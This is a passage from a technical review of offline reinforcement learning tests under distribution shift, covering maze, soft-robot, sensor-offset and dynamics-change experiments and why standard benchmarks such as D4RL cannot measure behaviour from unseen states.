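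| Medium | Region deleted, start inside it | 0 | 0 | 36.7 |
| Medium | 20% of region kept, start inside it | 0 | 0 | 52.2 |
| Large | All data, usual start | 20.8 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Large | Region deleted, start inside it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 20% of region kept, start inside it | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

In the large maze, one method never reached the goal without data from the region, but reached it nearly half the time with a fifth of that data. Calling both cases "out of distribution" would hide this difference. The other methods never succeeded even with that data, so a few recorded examples are not enough for some algorithms.

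RAD's partial success in the medium maze depends on measuring similarity between states by straight-line distance on the map, an assumption the data did not supply. The assumption suits mazes, though two nearby points can be on opposite sides of a wall. A simpler variant also retrieved nearby states, but did not check that they led to success or estimate how long the trip would take. It reached the goal 13.3 per cent of the time.

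The result doesn't conflict with the proof that no algorithm can succeed in every environment consistent with the data. If the deleted region had contained an extra wall, RAD would have learned the same policy and might have walked into the wall. The experiment tested one of the mazes consistent with the data, and in that maze the unrecorded region resembled the recorded ones.

*RAD* includes a milder test on simulated robots. The policies learned from all the data recorded while another policy trained until it became moderately good. The researchers then started the learned policies in states from a dataset that an untrained policy had produced. On a hopping robot, RAD's score fell from 100.4 with the usual starting states to 90.2, while conservative Q-learning's fell from 95.0 to 63.6.

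Most of these starts were probably rare in the training data rather than unseen, because the data include the other policy's earliest and worst attempts. One baseline, MOPO, which plans with a learned model of the dynamics, even doubled its score on a two-legged walker, from 39.0 to 78.6. Either the new starts were no harder for it, or the two scores are not comparable. MOPO also beat RAD on a running robot, 62.3 to 39.2.

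### Targets on the untrained side

He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *DiSA-IQL*, simulated a soft snake robot that moves by changing the air pressure along its body. The state includes the target's position relative to the robot, so a new target means a new state. They trained policies on targets to the left and tested them on 500 targets from both sides.

DiSA-IQL is implicit Q-learning with an extra penalty. The success rate in the second test combines results from the trained left side and the untrained right side. The last column gives an estimated success rate for the right side alone, assuming that half of the targets were on each side and that every method did as well on the left as in the ordinary test.

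| Method | Success, ordinary test | Success, left and right targets | Estimated success on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 99.2% | 58.8% | 18% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 65.8% | 33.2% | 1% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 93.3% | 75.8% | 58% |
| DiSA-IQL | 100% | 91.2% | 82% |

Cloning beat implicit Q-learning in the ordinary test but clearly lost to it when the test included targets on the right. Reaching a target on the right is nearly a mirror image of a recorded task, so the robot could use what it had learned on the left if the network captured the symmetry. The data probably contained no states with a target far to the right, but it may have contained some with a target slightly to the right, from times when the robot overshot.

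The penalty does not make the robot careful on the right, even though the name stands for "distribution-shift-aware". He and colleagues intend the penalty to be larger for state-action pairs that are rarer in the data. For a pair that appears $N$ times, the penalty is proportional to $(\log N)/N$, with a ceiling that depends on the number of states.

As the formula is written, though, a pair that appears once has a penalty of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Positions and pressures vary continuously, so nearly every pair appears only once unless the method groups similar ones. The penalty also applies only to recorded pairs, and its weight falls to zero during training. The formula therefore doesn't explain why DiSA-IQL clearly did better.

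Conservative Q-learning did worst, and its robot moved unsteadily and took the longest paths. He and colleagues blame excessive conservatism, but they say more tuning might help, and the method also failed on a third of the ordinary targets. The result is therefore weak evidence against pessimism in general, but it does show that low value estimates alone do not make a policy's movements cautious.

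### Familiar places, wrong readings

Ada and colleagues tested FORL, their method for correcting unknown sensor offsets, with offsets taken from real-world time series. They compared it with the same policies without the correction. These are the average scores in a large maze.

| Policy | Uncorrected | With FORL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Q-learning | 3.5 | 38.8 |
| TD3+BC | 3.0 | 34.4 |
| RORL | 2.8 | 71.9 |

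RORL is an offline algorithm designed to withstand disturbed observations, but alone it did no better than the others. An offset that lasts a whole episode can be much larger than the small disturbances such methods are designed for, and averaging several readings does not remove it. After FORL corrected most of the offset, RORL did best, perhaps because it tolerated the remaining error.

Offsets a quarter as large still made the scores of policies without FORL drop suddenly, while FORL's score declined gradually. FORL had an advantage in this comparison because it forecast each offset from the true offsets of earlier episodes. When Ada and colleagues withheld that history, the part of FORL that infers the state from recent movements still scored about two and a half times as high as uncorrected diffusion Q-learning.

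The true positions in this test were mostly ordinary places in the maze, so the policies failed because they acted on wrong positions, not because they lacked data on the true ones. FORL corrects the input but does not make the agent more cautious. In the first steps of an episode, before it has any movements to learn from, FORL subtracts the forecast offset and acts on the result.

### Heavier bodies and weaker motors

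Tests of changed dynamics usually alter the simulator after training. *GEM* (2026) scales the body masses of simulated robots while keeping the trained networks fixed, and compares its method with behaviour cloning. In AntMaze, every method's score fell to near zero. *GEM* concludes that this part of the test is uninformative because it cannot rank methods that all fail.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* covers more kinds of change, including gravity, body mass, friction and motor strength. Its policies learn from exploratory data and then infer the task from expert demonstrations. The robust versions plan for a worst case around those demonstrations, and their lead over the ordinary version grew as the changes became larger. This fits robust theory, though the broad exploratory data may have contained many of the states that the changed robots reached.

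In some tests, the training data already covers the test dynamics or related ones. *MOBODY* (2025) evaluates robots in a target environment, but its training set includes transitions from that environment as well as from a different one. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adds further disturbances after training, of three kinds and at three levels of severity. Two of the three kinds copy differences between its training environments, so the training data already reflects related changes.

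The remaining disturbance is adversarial and, after each step, moves the robot to the nearby state with the lowest estimated value. Under all three kinds of disturbance, the paper's method lost less of its score than two earlier methods. This measure can make a weak policy look robust, because a policy that scores 20 in the undisturbed environment has fewer points to lose than one that scores 90.

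A robot with heavier limbs may still pass through postures recorded in the data and only respond differently to the same commands. A drop in reward can therefore come from wrong predictions in familiar states, from reaching unfamiliar ones, or from both, and the score alone cannot separate the two effects.

### What can a good score show?

Testing a policy in the new environment provides evidence about its performance there without any assumption about the training data. If one DiSA-IQL policy produced all 500 snake results and the researchers drew the targets independently, then by Hoeffding's inequality its true success rate is above 85 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This figure applies only to that policy and to targets drawn in the same way, so a different mix of left and right targets would change it.

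Measuring how a policy performs from unseen states requires running it from those states. For example, a hospital with no six-year-olds in its data could only measure how well the policy works for them by using it to treat them.

The calculation also fails if researchers use the test results to choose the policy. Mediratta and colleagues avoided this by tuning on a separate set of levels. Without such a separation, as in the survival-instinct experiments, a high score shows only that some setting works, and someone with only the dataset might not have found it.

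### Why standard benchmarks cannot answer the question

The most common test for offline algorithms is D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots and mazes. A policy usually learns from one dataset and then runs in the same simulator from the standard starting states. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (Nguyen and Yoo, 2025) reports state-of-the-art performance on D4RL with a faster relative of diffusion Q-learning. That result measures average reward in the training environment and doesn't show how the policy performs from other starting states. Diffusion Q-learning, which the paper describes as a strong method on D4RL, is the policy that scored 3.5 with shifted readings.

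A standard score estimates $V^\pi(\rho)$, the policy's average value over the usual starting states $\rho$. Policies that act differently only in states they never reach from those starting states get the same score, however many test episodes the researchers run.

Scores on standard tests include the reward a policy loses when it drifts into states outside the data during an episode, as in the experiments of Park and colleagues. But they do not show whether the policy stayed within the data or left it and recovered.

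A good standard score also does not predict a good score elsewhere. In the medium maze, DiffuserLite scored within nine points of RAD from the usual start but never reached the goal from the deleted region. The Rotational Reacher policies showed a similar gap between recorded and new shoulder positions.

Removing a region from the training data and starting the policy there ensures that the test begins in unseen states, but it doesn't measure caution. In AntMaze, a robot that stands still and one that falls over both score zero, so RAD's success rate of 36.7 per cent doesn't distinguish between these failures in the other 63.3 per cent of attempts. Experiments with state recovery, such as those on SCAS, come closer by counting how long the robot stays in the deleted region, but a robot can also leave quickly by acting recklessly. To detect caution, a test would have to score a harmful action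 below a refusal to act, as a hospital would.
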